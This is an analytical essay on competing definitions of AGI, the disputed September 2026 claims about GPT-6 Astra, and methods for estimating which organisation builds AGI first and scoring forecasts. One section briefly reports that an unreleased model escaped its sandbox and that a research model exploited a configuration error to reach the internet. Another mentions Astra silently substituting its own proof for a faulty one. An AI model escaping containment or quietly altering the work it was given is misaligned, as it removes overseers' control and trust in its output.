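- **Expert:** at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- **Virtuoso:** at least as good as the 99th percentile
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a translation system is compared with people who know both languages. Morris and colleagues put the 2023 version of ChatGPT at the emerging level. By this scheme, a weak form of AGI has existed for years, and it is useful to ask which level a new model has reached.

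The paper doesn't supply a fixed set of tasks, so an independent body would have to choose them and recruit skilled people for each. The test would still exclude physical work.

Google DeepMind's second criterion, the cognitive framework of March 2026, requires a system to match the median adult on all ten faculties the framework lists. The company also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties whose existing tests were weakest. Once good tests exist, any university that can recruit a representative sample of adults could run them.

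This standard is stricter than "median" suggests. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be at or above the median on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share is higher, but most people would still fail. Meeting the standard is also little evidence of expertise, since a system could match the median adult on all ten faculties and be useless as a surgeon or a tax lawyer.

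### The abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and others, requires a system to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It awards up to 10 points for each of ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Kahn calls the most empirically validated model of human cognition. A system that scored 100 would be AGI.

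| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Outside researchers with access to a model could repeat most of this test, although some parts need human graders. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90, which sounds close to AGI, but it would forget each day's work by the next morning. The test also leaves out physical skill and doesn't check whether a system can combine its abilities in a long project.

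The zeros for storing memories are open to dispute because developers now let their models write notes that carry information from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues regard some such workarounds, including very long inputs, as "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. Greg Brockman disagrees in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He thinks it is a detail whether memory sits in the model's parameters or in a notepad, as long as the system can learn from its user and adapt. His view suits a test of usefulness. But to count as memory, notes would need to do everything memory does for people, including letting a worker get better at a job through practice, and anyone tracking AGI should test that directly.

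### Ten difficult tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, at the end of 2024. They chose ten tasks for AI to complete by the end of 2027, and eight passes would be strong evidence of generality:

1. follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
2. do the same for a new novel
3. write short biographies without making things up
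4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
7. write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
8. write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar
9. make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. convert any mathematical proof from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

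A panel of judges could run this test but would have trouble agreeing on the seventh and eighth tasks. Three of the ten tasks are at prize-winning level, so a system must complete at least one of those to reach eight. Almost no human could pass, so eight successes would be impressive, but a failure wouldn't show that a system falls short of an ordinary person. None of the ten tasks involves a body or long-term work with other people.

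### Forecasting questions

Forecasting websites need exact wording because someone must eventually decide who was right. Metaculus, one of the best known, has two long-running questions about AGI. For "weakly general" AI, one system must:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation
- score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns
- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages
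- explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The question about the "first general AI system" has stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and be able to direct a robot that assembles a complicated model car.

Independent testers could run most of these tests, and the pass marks leave little room for argument. But the questions are old, and they include tests that have lost much of their value. A system could pass all four parts of the weak version and still be unable to do an office job. Both questions require a single system to do everything and to be able to discuss what it is doing, and other criteria should copy this rule.

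### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. Brockman ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He suggested that people might later decide AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model, and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that when reporters pressed him, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide for themselves. OpenAI's launch page did not claim that Astra was AGI.

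The firmer claims came from OpenAI's suppliers. On Saturday Chase Lochmiller, head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, called the city "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia's Huang replied on Sunday that "AGI has arrived", congratulated OpenAI and said 400,000 more Nvidia processors were on the way.

Both men stood to gain. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and Crusoe had been raising about $3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang also had no inside role in building Astra, so his announcement adds little to Brockman's.

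On the same Sunday, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for extreme caution and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. His view is compatible with Huang's, although The Next Web presented them as opposites, because someone who thought AGI had arrived might be especially likely to ask for a slowdown.

### The replies

ARC Prize, whose benchmark OpenAI had featured in its announcement, declined to support the claim. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated this after testing Astra, explaining that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and a set of small games can test only a small part of that ability. This is a good example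 of a criterion fixed in advance, since ARC Prize kept to it despite an obvious interest in treating a record score on its own test as historic.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance on the day of its release. He expected it to do best where answers can be checked automatically and to struggle with open-ended work. As far as he knew, no AI had completed any of the ten tasks in his bet. A few days later, he replied to Huang that announcing AGI without first defining it confused the debate, and that Astra fell short of the usual definitions (Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026)).

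Walsh pointed out that ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of human intelligence, and doubted that any single test of AGI would ever exist. Johnson went further, arguing that nobody could judge that Astra had reached AGI without a stable definition, an argument that applies equally to confident claims that it hasn't.

Musser also quotes Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, who thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less reading and computing power than Astra. Ben Goertzel had used Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked creativity. Goertzel is a highly skilled programmer and mathematician, so doing what he can do, but faster, would satisfy several of the definitions above.

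The heads of other companies were also unconvinced. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said AGI was still far off, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it would take a few more years, according to Xataka's *Para Jensen Huang, "la AGI ha llegado" con GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, whose contract with Microsoft had long given Microsoft a financial reason to say that AGI was distant. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", though late in 2025 he had said, "Okay, fine, we built AGIs" (NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*).

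### The case for the claim

Brockman and Huang defended their claim badly, but there is a serious argument for it, based on what "general" meant to the people who popularised the term. Goertzel's early book on AGI defined it as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve problems that were unknown when the systems were built. Astra arguably meets this definition, which doesn't require a system to be better than people or good at everything.

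Blaise Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete" because a system that masters it can attempt almost any task a person can describe, which is another reason to expect such generality from a language model. A model can also use other software to make up for its weaknesses.

The results on unfamiliar games support the argument. With OpenAI's memory features and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had predicted that people would remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra's notes also contained compact descriptions of each game's objects and rules. Marcus, who has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called that "extraordinarily vindicating".

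Astra also did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at ordinary work. According to Business Standard, Astra took about 40 minutes for a task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for Sol, and got a better score. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests workflow automation, up from Sol's 18.1%.

Some critics dismissed the game results too quickly. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites researchers who attribute Astra's records to heavily optimised prompts. Prompt optimisation doesn't explain the gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, because that gap came mainly from how much the system could remember.

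However, efficiency depends on what one counts. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost about $342 a game, or 27 times as much. Astra learned from fewer moves than people did but used far more resources, which is close to Bach's objection.

The case is therefore strong if AGI means a system that can attempt nearly anything and learn as it goes, but much weaker if AGI must match people reliably. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, takes a position between the two in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It had forecast that a first stage of AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2030, and now thinks that stage has been reached. Forrester deserves credit for setting its criterion in advance, but the criterion is low, since a first-stage system only has to work well within a specific domain under close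 supervision. Many people would call such a system a good specialist tool.

### The AGI Society's review

On 10 September the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, published a review comparing the public evidence on Astra with a long list of proposed tests. Its premise was that no generally accepted test of AGI exists. The review uses three kinds of evidence.

Astra itself was tested on some benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath and OSWorld 2.0. It scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional tasks in real software. Most of the results came from OpenAI, but ARC Prize ran its own test. The results show what Astra can do at a computer, but a percentage without a human score for comparison doesn't show whether a person would do better.

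For others, including Turing's imitation game, the Society relied on earlier models and marked the entries "Prior GPT evidence". Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, found in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was told to play a persona. Astra would probably do as well, but a developer can change how a model talks, so the older result should not be reported as Astra's.

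The only evidence on the Lovelace Test was also older. A machine passes if it creates something that its designers can't explain from its design. Engineers can't use a large neural network's design to explain most of what it writes, so on a loose reading almost any language model passes. On a strict reading, the judges would have to rule out the possibility that the model had adapted its creation from something in its training data.

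Astra had no direct result on the remaining tests. The review names several that need a body or a long period in the real world. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. In the Robot Student Test, a robot takes a university course alongside people. In Nilsson's Employment Test, a system has to do the jobs people are paid for. The missing results leave the claim unproven under any criterion that includes these abilities, though they don't count as failures.

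### Several systems are not one system

The Society also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. A more capable model had produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped formalise and verify it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not of Astra's ability to discover mathematics.

Suppose AGI requires ten abilities and a company has three systems. The first has abilities 1 to 6, the second 4 to 8 and the third 7 to 10. Together they cover all ten, but no single system has more than six. A real job often needs several abilities at once, and a system that can do only one part can't detect when its work causes trouble in another. Combining results from different companies makes this problem worse. The Society's list includes laboratory robots that run experiments and Waymo's self-driving cars, and an employer can't use them all as a single worker.

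The same problem arises with one model under different settings. OpenAI's scores for Astra can come from different effort settings, and the public version of Astra refuses some of the cyber-security work that the company tested. A company could fairly address this problem by connecting its systems into one product that decides which part handles each task. That product should then take every test with the same settings and limits.

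### Verdicts on Astra

The next table applies some of these criteria to Astra, using the evidence from September 2026.

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas) | Works across language, software, science and games | Yes, as did earlier models |
| Levels of AGI: emerging | Clearly better than the chatbots of 2023 | Yes |
| Levels of AGI: competent | Excellent at mathematics and programming; no comparison with skilled adults on most other tasks | Possible, not shown |
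| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench; no test across occupations | Not shown |
| Median adult on all ten faculties | Several faculties lack good tests | Not shown |
| 100 points for the abilities of a well-educated adult | GPT-5 had 57, with none for storing memories | Probably not |
| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | None completed by 3 September, as far as Marcus knew | No |
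| Builds a company worth $1 billion | "A hypothetical", according to an analyst in Fortune (2026) | Not shown |

Astra comes closest to passing another Marcus–Brundage task in mathematics, where it can turn written arguments into formal code. But the task requires translating any proof faithfully, and the experiment in which Astra silently corrected a faulty proof shows that it can substitute a valid proof of its own. Good play on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that it could pass the video-game task, though commercial games are far larger and less tidy.

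Brockman could cite the first two rows to defend his opinion and Marcus the last three, even if they agreed on every test result. A tracker should therefore report a verdict with its criterion and date, for example "emerging AGI under *Levels of AGI*, September 2026". "AGI: yes" alone would be useless to a reader who had a different criterion in mind.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

For several years, a great deal of money depended on how AGI was defined. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling any model short of AGI. The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent would decide when AGI had been reached. OpenAI could therefore have gained by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft had reason to resist. In 2023 the two companies reportedly agreed on a profit threshold of $100 billion, which gave Microsoft much better protection because OpenAI did not expect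 to break even until 2030.

OpenAI and Microsoft announced a change to the arrangement in October 2025, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to the models no longer depended on AGI. But OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

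Press reports put OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at 20% of revenue. At a revenue run rate of $50 billion, that would be $10 billion a year, so the panel's decision could have affected billions of dollars in payments. The companies did not publish a test for the panel to use. Its members would have had to choose between the rows of the table above, with lawyers on each side arguing for different ones.

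The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft may no longer exist. In a September interview, Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman he thought AGI was "finally" out of the agreement, and Brockman didn't correct him. That is weak evidence, so a tracker should check Microsoft's filings for the current terms. Even under the 2025 terms, Brockman's remark would not have started the process, because he gave a personal opinion and OpenAI made no formal declaration.

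## Estimating each organisation's chance of success

A verdict on Astra applies to one model in one month, but an organisation's chance of success depends on what it and its rivals do next. A tracker can estimate that chance by splitting the question into smaller ones and giving each a probability. Many of these probabilities will be guesses, but other people can see them, change them and recalculate the result.

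It is usually best to estimate each organisation's chance of being first to build AGI. Only one can be first, so these chances, plus the chance that nobody succeeds, must add up to 100%. The chances of ever succeeding can add up to more than 100%, because several organisations could eventually build AGI.

### Splitting the question

1. Does anyone build AGI by a given date?
2. If so, does it come from today's methods, meaning large neural networks that developers pre-train on text and improve with reinforcement learning?
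3. If today's methods are enough, which developer is first?
4. If they aren't, who is first?

For any one developer, the answers combine like this:

chance of being first by the date = chance of AGI by the date × (chance of today's methods × share if they work + chance of a new method × share if it takes one)

The last two questions need separate answers because they favour different organisations. A start-up working on world models has almost no chance if language models are enough, and a much better one if they aren't. A rich developer keeps some chance either way, since it can copy or buy a new method and already has the chips to scale it up.

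The second answer depends on the date in the first. If AGI arrives within three years, it will almost certainly come from today's methods, because hardly anyone will have had time to invent a new method, test it and scale it up. Someone who doubts that language models can lead to AGI should therefore give a low probability to AGI arriving early. The tracker must also decide in advance what counts as a new method, because a future system might combine a language model with a world model.

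### How far away AGI might be

On 26 October 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. In early June the median had been December 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), its median expert chose 2050 and its median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on other questions) chose 2047, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. People who study AI full-time disagree as widely. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project once had a median of around 2031, while Ege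 Erdil of the company Mechanize has argued that AGI is several decades away.

Because the definitions differ, a tracker shouldn't average these dates. But the dates vary so widely that any estimate should cover both early and late arrival.

### A lead and the time remaining

Suppose one developer is two months ahead of its only rival. Each makes an average of 12 months' worth of progress a year, with a standard deviation of three months, and their luck is independent. After a year, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 months. If the gap is normally distributed, the leader has a 68% chance of still being ahead. After 15 years, the standard deviation is 4.2 × √15, or about 16 months, and the chance is only 55%.

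Real leads have been less secure than that. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists which company topped Arena's text leaderboard (formerly LMArena) at the end of each month, according to the betting site Polymarket. Google led from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic from February to September, and Google again in October. The results below compare each month with later ones.

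| Time between the two months | Pairs of months | Same company in front |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14 | 12 (86%) |
| 3 months | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| 6 months | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| 12 months | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The company leading Arena at the end of one month was usually not leading six months later, though the sample is tiny, the pairs overlap, and Arena measures which answers people prefer in a chat. In August, TechCentral's *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026) described Google as trying to catch up, two months before Google regained first place.

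Over 15 years, the winner may be an organisation that isn't on today's list, just as Anthropic was missing from the 2020 survey. Forty-one forecasters on Metaculus gave about even odds that at least two new leading AI laboratories would appear. Competitors can also merge, and a new method can make years of experience with the old one much less valuable.

### When resources predict success

Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that money speeds up a project only after scientists know what the remaining problems are. As an example, they say the United States could have spent 40% of its national income on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. By 1942, physicists had divided the work into separate tasks, such as enriching uranium and designing explosive lenses, that thousands of people could work on at once.

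Levin and Maas call this later period the "runway". They say a problem has a small "surface area" when it depends on a few people having the right ideas in the right order, and a large one when many teams can work on different parts of it. During the runway, resources should predict success fairly well. Before that, a rich organisation can spend heavily without making progress. The American defence agency DARPA did this between 1983 and 1993, when it spent about $100 million a year on what people would now call AGI.

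They describe three possibilities: AGI research is approaching the runway, it is already there, or there is no runway because one cheap discovery will suddenly complete the work. They consider the third unlikely, since the atomic bomb, the Moon landings and the human genome all took large-scale engineering. That comparison is weaker than it looks because people remember those projects together for their size, so the list leaves out technologies that needed only a clever idea.

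Their paper proposes six signs that the runway is near. The last column of the table applies them to late 2026.

| Sign | What to look for | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known sub-problems | A list of problems whose solutions would together produce AGI | Partly. Researchers can list missing abilities, such as storing long-term memories, but disagree on what would supply them |
| Production function | A formula linking chips, data and time to results | Partly. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses text, but not when it becomes AGI |
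| Capital intensiveness | Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights | Mostly yes |
| Parallelism | Several ways around each obstacle | Partly. Alternatives exist, but the leading developers rely heavily on language models |
| Fast feedback | Quick tests of whether an idea works | Yes in programming and mathematics, no for research judgement |
| Behaviour of key actors | Sudden demands for money, or secretive and nationalistic government policy | Yes for companies, less clearly for governments |

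In 2020, Levin and Maas thought the runway was still some way off. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full engineering plan, none had even a few billion dollars a year, and there were no credible rumours of a secret government programme. They estimated that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year, more than they thought private companies could afford.

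That argument from money now supports the opposite conclusion. Anthropic spent $18.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. If its fourth-quarter spending matches the third quarter's, its total for the year will be nearly $29 billion. Together with the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend, that makes about $79 billion for two private companies. Part of this pays for serving customers, and $80 billion bought more in 2020, but the change since then is still very large.

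Heavy spending is only moderate evidence that AGI is near, because a company might buy the same chips to sell more of its present products. Yann LeCun believes the industry is spending on the wrong approach. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The failures of AI agents on open-ended research support his view, and so does METR's finding that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. But the best score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months under the same harness, which would be unlikely if the method had reached its limits.

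The evidence suggests that money reliably buys progress on work that a computer can check, but nobody yet knows whether progress on other work will follow. A tracker should therefore let resources raise a developer's share much more in scenarios where today's methods work than in scenarios where they don't.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. It has five entries:

- **Specialist:** an AI company with the best released model, dependent on investors and rented chips
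- **Conglomerate:** a technology group with its own chips and large profits from other businesses
- **Follower:** an open-weight developer about six months behind, with far less compute
- **Start-up:** a small company working on a new method, with no product
- **Someone else:** every other organisation, including governments and companies that don't exist yet

The tracker's first scenario is that AGI arrives by the end of 2029 through today's methods, with starting shares of 30%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 25%. These shares are based on how often organisations of each type have produced frontier models and do not yet take current results into account.

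Three capability indexes then put Specialist first. The tracker judges that each result is twice as probable if Specialist will be the first to AGI as if somebody else will, a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the three ratios gives 8, but the indexes use many of the same benchmarks, so the second and third results largely repeat the first. If the errors of any two indexes have a correlation of 0.8, three agreeing indexes are worth only

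3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8) ≈ 1.15 independent ones

and the combined ratio is 2^1.15, or about 2.2. The correction matters a great deal. With a ratio of 8 Specialist's share would rise to 74%, and with 2.2 it rises to 44%.

Conglomerate gets a ratio of 1.5 for its chips and profits. The tracker multiplies each starting share by its ratio, then divides each result by the total so that the shares add up to 100% again. For Specialist, that is 30 × 2.2 = 66 out of a total of 151. The tracker also gives each developer a second share, for the scenario where a new method is needed, and combines the two sets of shares, weighting today's methods at 90% and a new one at 10%.

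| Developer | Starting share | Likelihood ratio | Share if today's methods work | Share if a new method is needed | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 30% | 2.2 | 43.7% | 20% | 41.3% |
| Conglomerate | 30% | 1.5 | 29.8% | 25% | 29.3% |
| Follower | 10% | 1 | 6.6% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Start-up | 5% | 1 | 3.3% | 15% | 4.5% |
| Someone else | 25% | 1 | 16.6% | 35% | 18.4% |

For AGI between 2030 and 2041, the tracker changes four things:

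- The starting shares become 15%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 50%, because new organisations have time to appear.
- The ratios for Specialist's lead and Conglomerate's resources both fall to 1.2.
- Today's methods and a new method are equally likely.
- The shares if a new method is needed become 10%, 15%, 5%, 10% and 60%.

The tracker gives a 25% probability to AGI by the end of 2029, 35% to AGI between 2030 and 2041, and 40% to no AGI by the end of 2041. These probabilities fall between what Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would suggest.

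| Developer | Share if AGI arrives by 2029 | Share if AGI arrives in 2030–2041 | Chance of being first by the end of 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 41.3% | 13.4% | 15% |
| Conglomerate | 29.3% | 18.7% | 14% |
| Follower | 6.5% | 7.2% | 4% |
| Start-up | 4.5% | 7.3% | 4% |
| Someone else | 18.4% | 53.4% | 23% |
| Nobody | | | 40% |

Specialist's total chance of success is 0.25 × 41.3% + 0.35 × 13.4% ≈ 15%. It is the clear favourite if AGI comes soon, but over the whole period it is only slightly ahead of Conglomerate, and "someone else" is more likely to succeed than either.

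The dates affect the result more than most of the evidence about Specialist does. If the tracker used 40% for each of the two periods, roughly in line with Metaculus, Specialist's chance would be 22%. If it used 5% and 20%, closer to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the chance would be 5%. Two trackers could agree completely about the company and still differ by a factor of more than four, so it is better to publish the shares for each period along with the total.

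### What can stop a leader

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

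Each pause lasted about two weeks or less. Even a month without progress would set a developer back only about 1.2 ECI points at the frontier's recent pace. OpenAI also recovered quickly after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. DeFi Rate reports that GPT-6.2 Astra joined one of Arena's indexes on 19 November. A six-month pause would do far more damage if rivals kept working. If every developer paused together, their ranking would stay the same, but AGI would come later and a current lead would matter less.

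A developer that depends on investors can also run short of money. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, describes OpenAI as "caught in a down-round trap". In a down round, a company sells shares for less than earlier investors paid, which can frighten off new investors and make staff shares less attractive. OpenAI's last private round valued it at $1.3 trillion, according to an Economist article republished in Russian by the Azerbaijani site Minval. But the same article reports that OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled between the second and third quarters, helped by discounts. OpenAI hasn't lost its funding, but that funding looks less secure than Google's.

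Companies that rent chips also risk losing access to them. Earlier in 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that most of Anthropic's compute was in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that at least two of those companies had military contracts. If they had dropped Anthropic, it could not have remained a frontier developer. Anthropic described the order differently, and its rising spending on compute shows that it kept access to chips. The tracker should still include the risk that a government could threaten a leading developer without passing a law.

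A government could also take over AGI development. In 2024 an official American commission on relations with China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the president might use the Defense Production Act to direct so many chips to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers dispute how far the Act goes. Forecasters on Metaculus expect such a project to start around February 2028, but they give only an 11% chance that the first AGI will come from a government project and an 87% chance that it will come from a for-profit company. These forecasts are compatible if the forecasters expect the government to pay companies to do the work.

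Losing senior staff has done less damage than the headlines suggest, at least at Google. Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, and several important researchers left after a reorganisation that summer, according to Segye Ilbo's *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도*. Google still released four new Gemini models within a few months and returned to the top of Arena. Departures might do more harm later if researchers take unpublished ideas to a rival.

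The leader could lose its lead if a rival stole its model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing a model's parameters. A thief would still need chips to run and improve the model, so theft helps a rival with plenty of chips most. Theft would move some of Specialist's share to Follower or "someone else".

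Finally, a leading organisation might choose to stop. Metaculus forecasters gave an 8% chance that OpenAI would act by 2031 on its promise to assist a rival that was close to AGI.

Small yearly risks add up. If a leader has a 10% chance each year of an event that permanently ends its lead, its chance of avoiding such an event is 81% over two years (0.9²) but only 21% over fifteen (0.9¹⁵). A tracker who has already lowered a leader's later share to account for this risk shouldn't subtract it again.

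### What forecasters expect

On several websites, people forecast which company will build AGI first or have the best model on a certain date. Alphabet was the favourite on Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025). It was still the favourite in June 2026, although Anthropic had passed OpenAI, according to figures shown beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* On Manifold, where people bet with play money, traders on *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* favoured OpenAI.

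The other odds in the table concern the best model on Arena. They come from Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025), Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, and DeFi Rate.

| Question | Date of the odds | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to AGI (Metaculus) | 2025 | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 26.0% |
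| First to AGI (Metaculus) | June 2026 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| First to reveal human-level AGI (Manifold) | November 2025 | 24% | 29% | 12% | about 35% |
| Top of Arena on 13 November 2026 (Good Judgment Open) | January 2026 | 41% | 20% | 13% | 26% |
| Best model at the end of 2026 (Polymarket) | June 2026 | 15% | 11% | 67% | about 7% |
| Best model at the end of November 2026 (Polymarket) | 24 November 2026 | 97.25% | under 2% | 1.45% | under 2% |

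Odds on which company will have the best model closely follow the current leader. Around January, when Google led Arena, a similar year-end market shown by the trading app Solflare gave Google's Gemini models a 51% chance. By June, Anthropic led and Google's chance on Polymarket was 15%. By late November, Google led again. People who bet in June seem to have expected Anthropic's lead to last much longer than leads usually do.

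Google's odds of being first to AGI barely changed over a similar period, which makes sense if the forecasters expect AGI to be years away. But a combined 18.9% for everyone outside the top three looks low, given that other forecasters on the same site thought two or more new leading laboratories were as likely as not to emerge. Only 78 people had answered the question by June, and Metaculus won't close it until the end of 2075, so forecasters have little reason to keep their answers up to date.

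### Flaws in the wording

In these betting markets, the "best AI model" is only the one that ranks first on one leaderboard at one moment. In November 2026 Google led Arena's text leaderboard, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had moved ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index.

Kalshi, another betting site, offers contracts on named models, while Polymarket's are on companies. In September Anthropic won on Polymarket, but every contract on Kalshi lost because none of the listed models had come first. Adding up Kalshi's prices for all the Claude models therefore doesn't give Anthropic's chance of winning. The two sites also check the leaderboard two hours apart and break ties differently. Polymarket's final tiebreaker is alphabetical order, which would favour Anthropic over Google.

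Markets on announcements are even easier to misread. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* shows a Kalshi contract with a 64% chance of "yes" before 2029. The contract settles as "yes" if any company, public or private, officially announces that it has achieved AGI, whether or not the claim is true. A tiny start-up could settle it with a press release, but Greg Brockman's personal opinion about Astra probably wouldn't count. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the same objection to a market on OpenAI, since the company might announce AGI as marketing. Metaculus, which requires a system to pass tests, implied a chance of only about one in three by the same date.

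Some questions have rules that don't match their titles. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* stood at 60%, but it resolves to "yes" if either country announces AGI, so the 60% doesn't indicate which is ahead. If nobody has succeeded by 2030, the Manifold market on human-level AGI will go to whoever has made the most progress, so its odds combine the chance of being first with the chance of leading at the deadline. *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* was to be settled by its creator's own judgement of the models.

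A forecast can also become outdated. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus's forecast still gave a 25% chance that "weakly general" AI had arrived by 23 September. Either many forecasters thought a qualifying system already existed but nobody had confirmed it, or they hadn't updated their answers.

### Recording and scoring forecasts

A tracker should write down each forecast with its exact wording, the date, the probabilities, the main reasons and the source that will settle it. If the tracker later changes their mind, they should add a new entry and never edit the old one.

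The Brier score is the usual way to score a forecast. For a question with several possible answers, the tracker gives the correct answer a value of 1 and every other answer 0, subtracts these values from the forecast probabilities, squares the differences and adds them up. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong answer.

For example, twenty-three people took part in Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, and the correct answer was "another organization".

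| Answer | Final crowd forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29% | 0.084 |
| Another organization | 28% | 0.518 |
| Google | 17% | 0.029 |
| Anthropic | 9% | 0.008 |
| xAI | 9% | 0.008 |
| DeepSeek | 6% | 0.004 |
| Meta | 3% | 0.001 |
| **Total** | | **0.65** |

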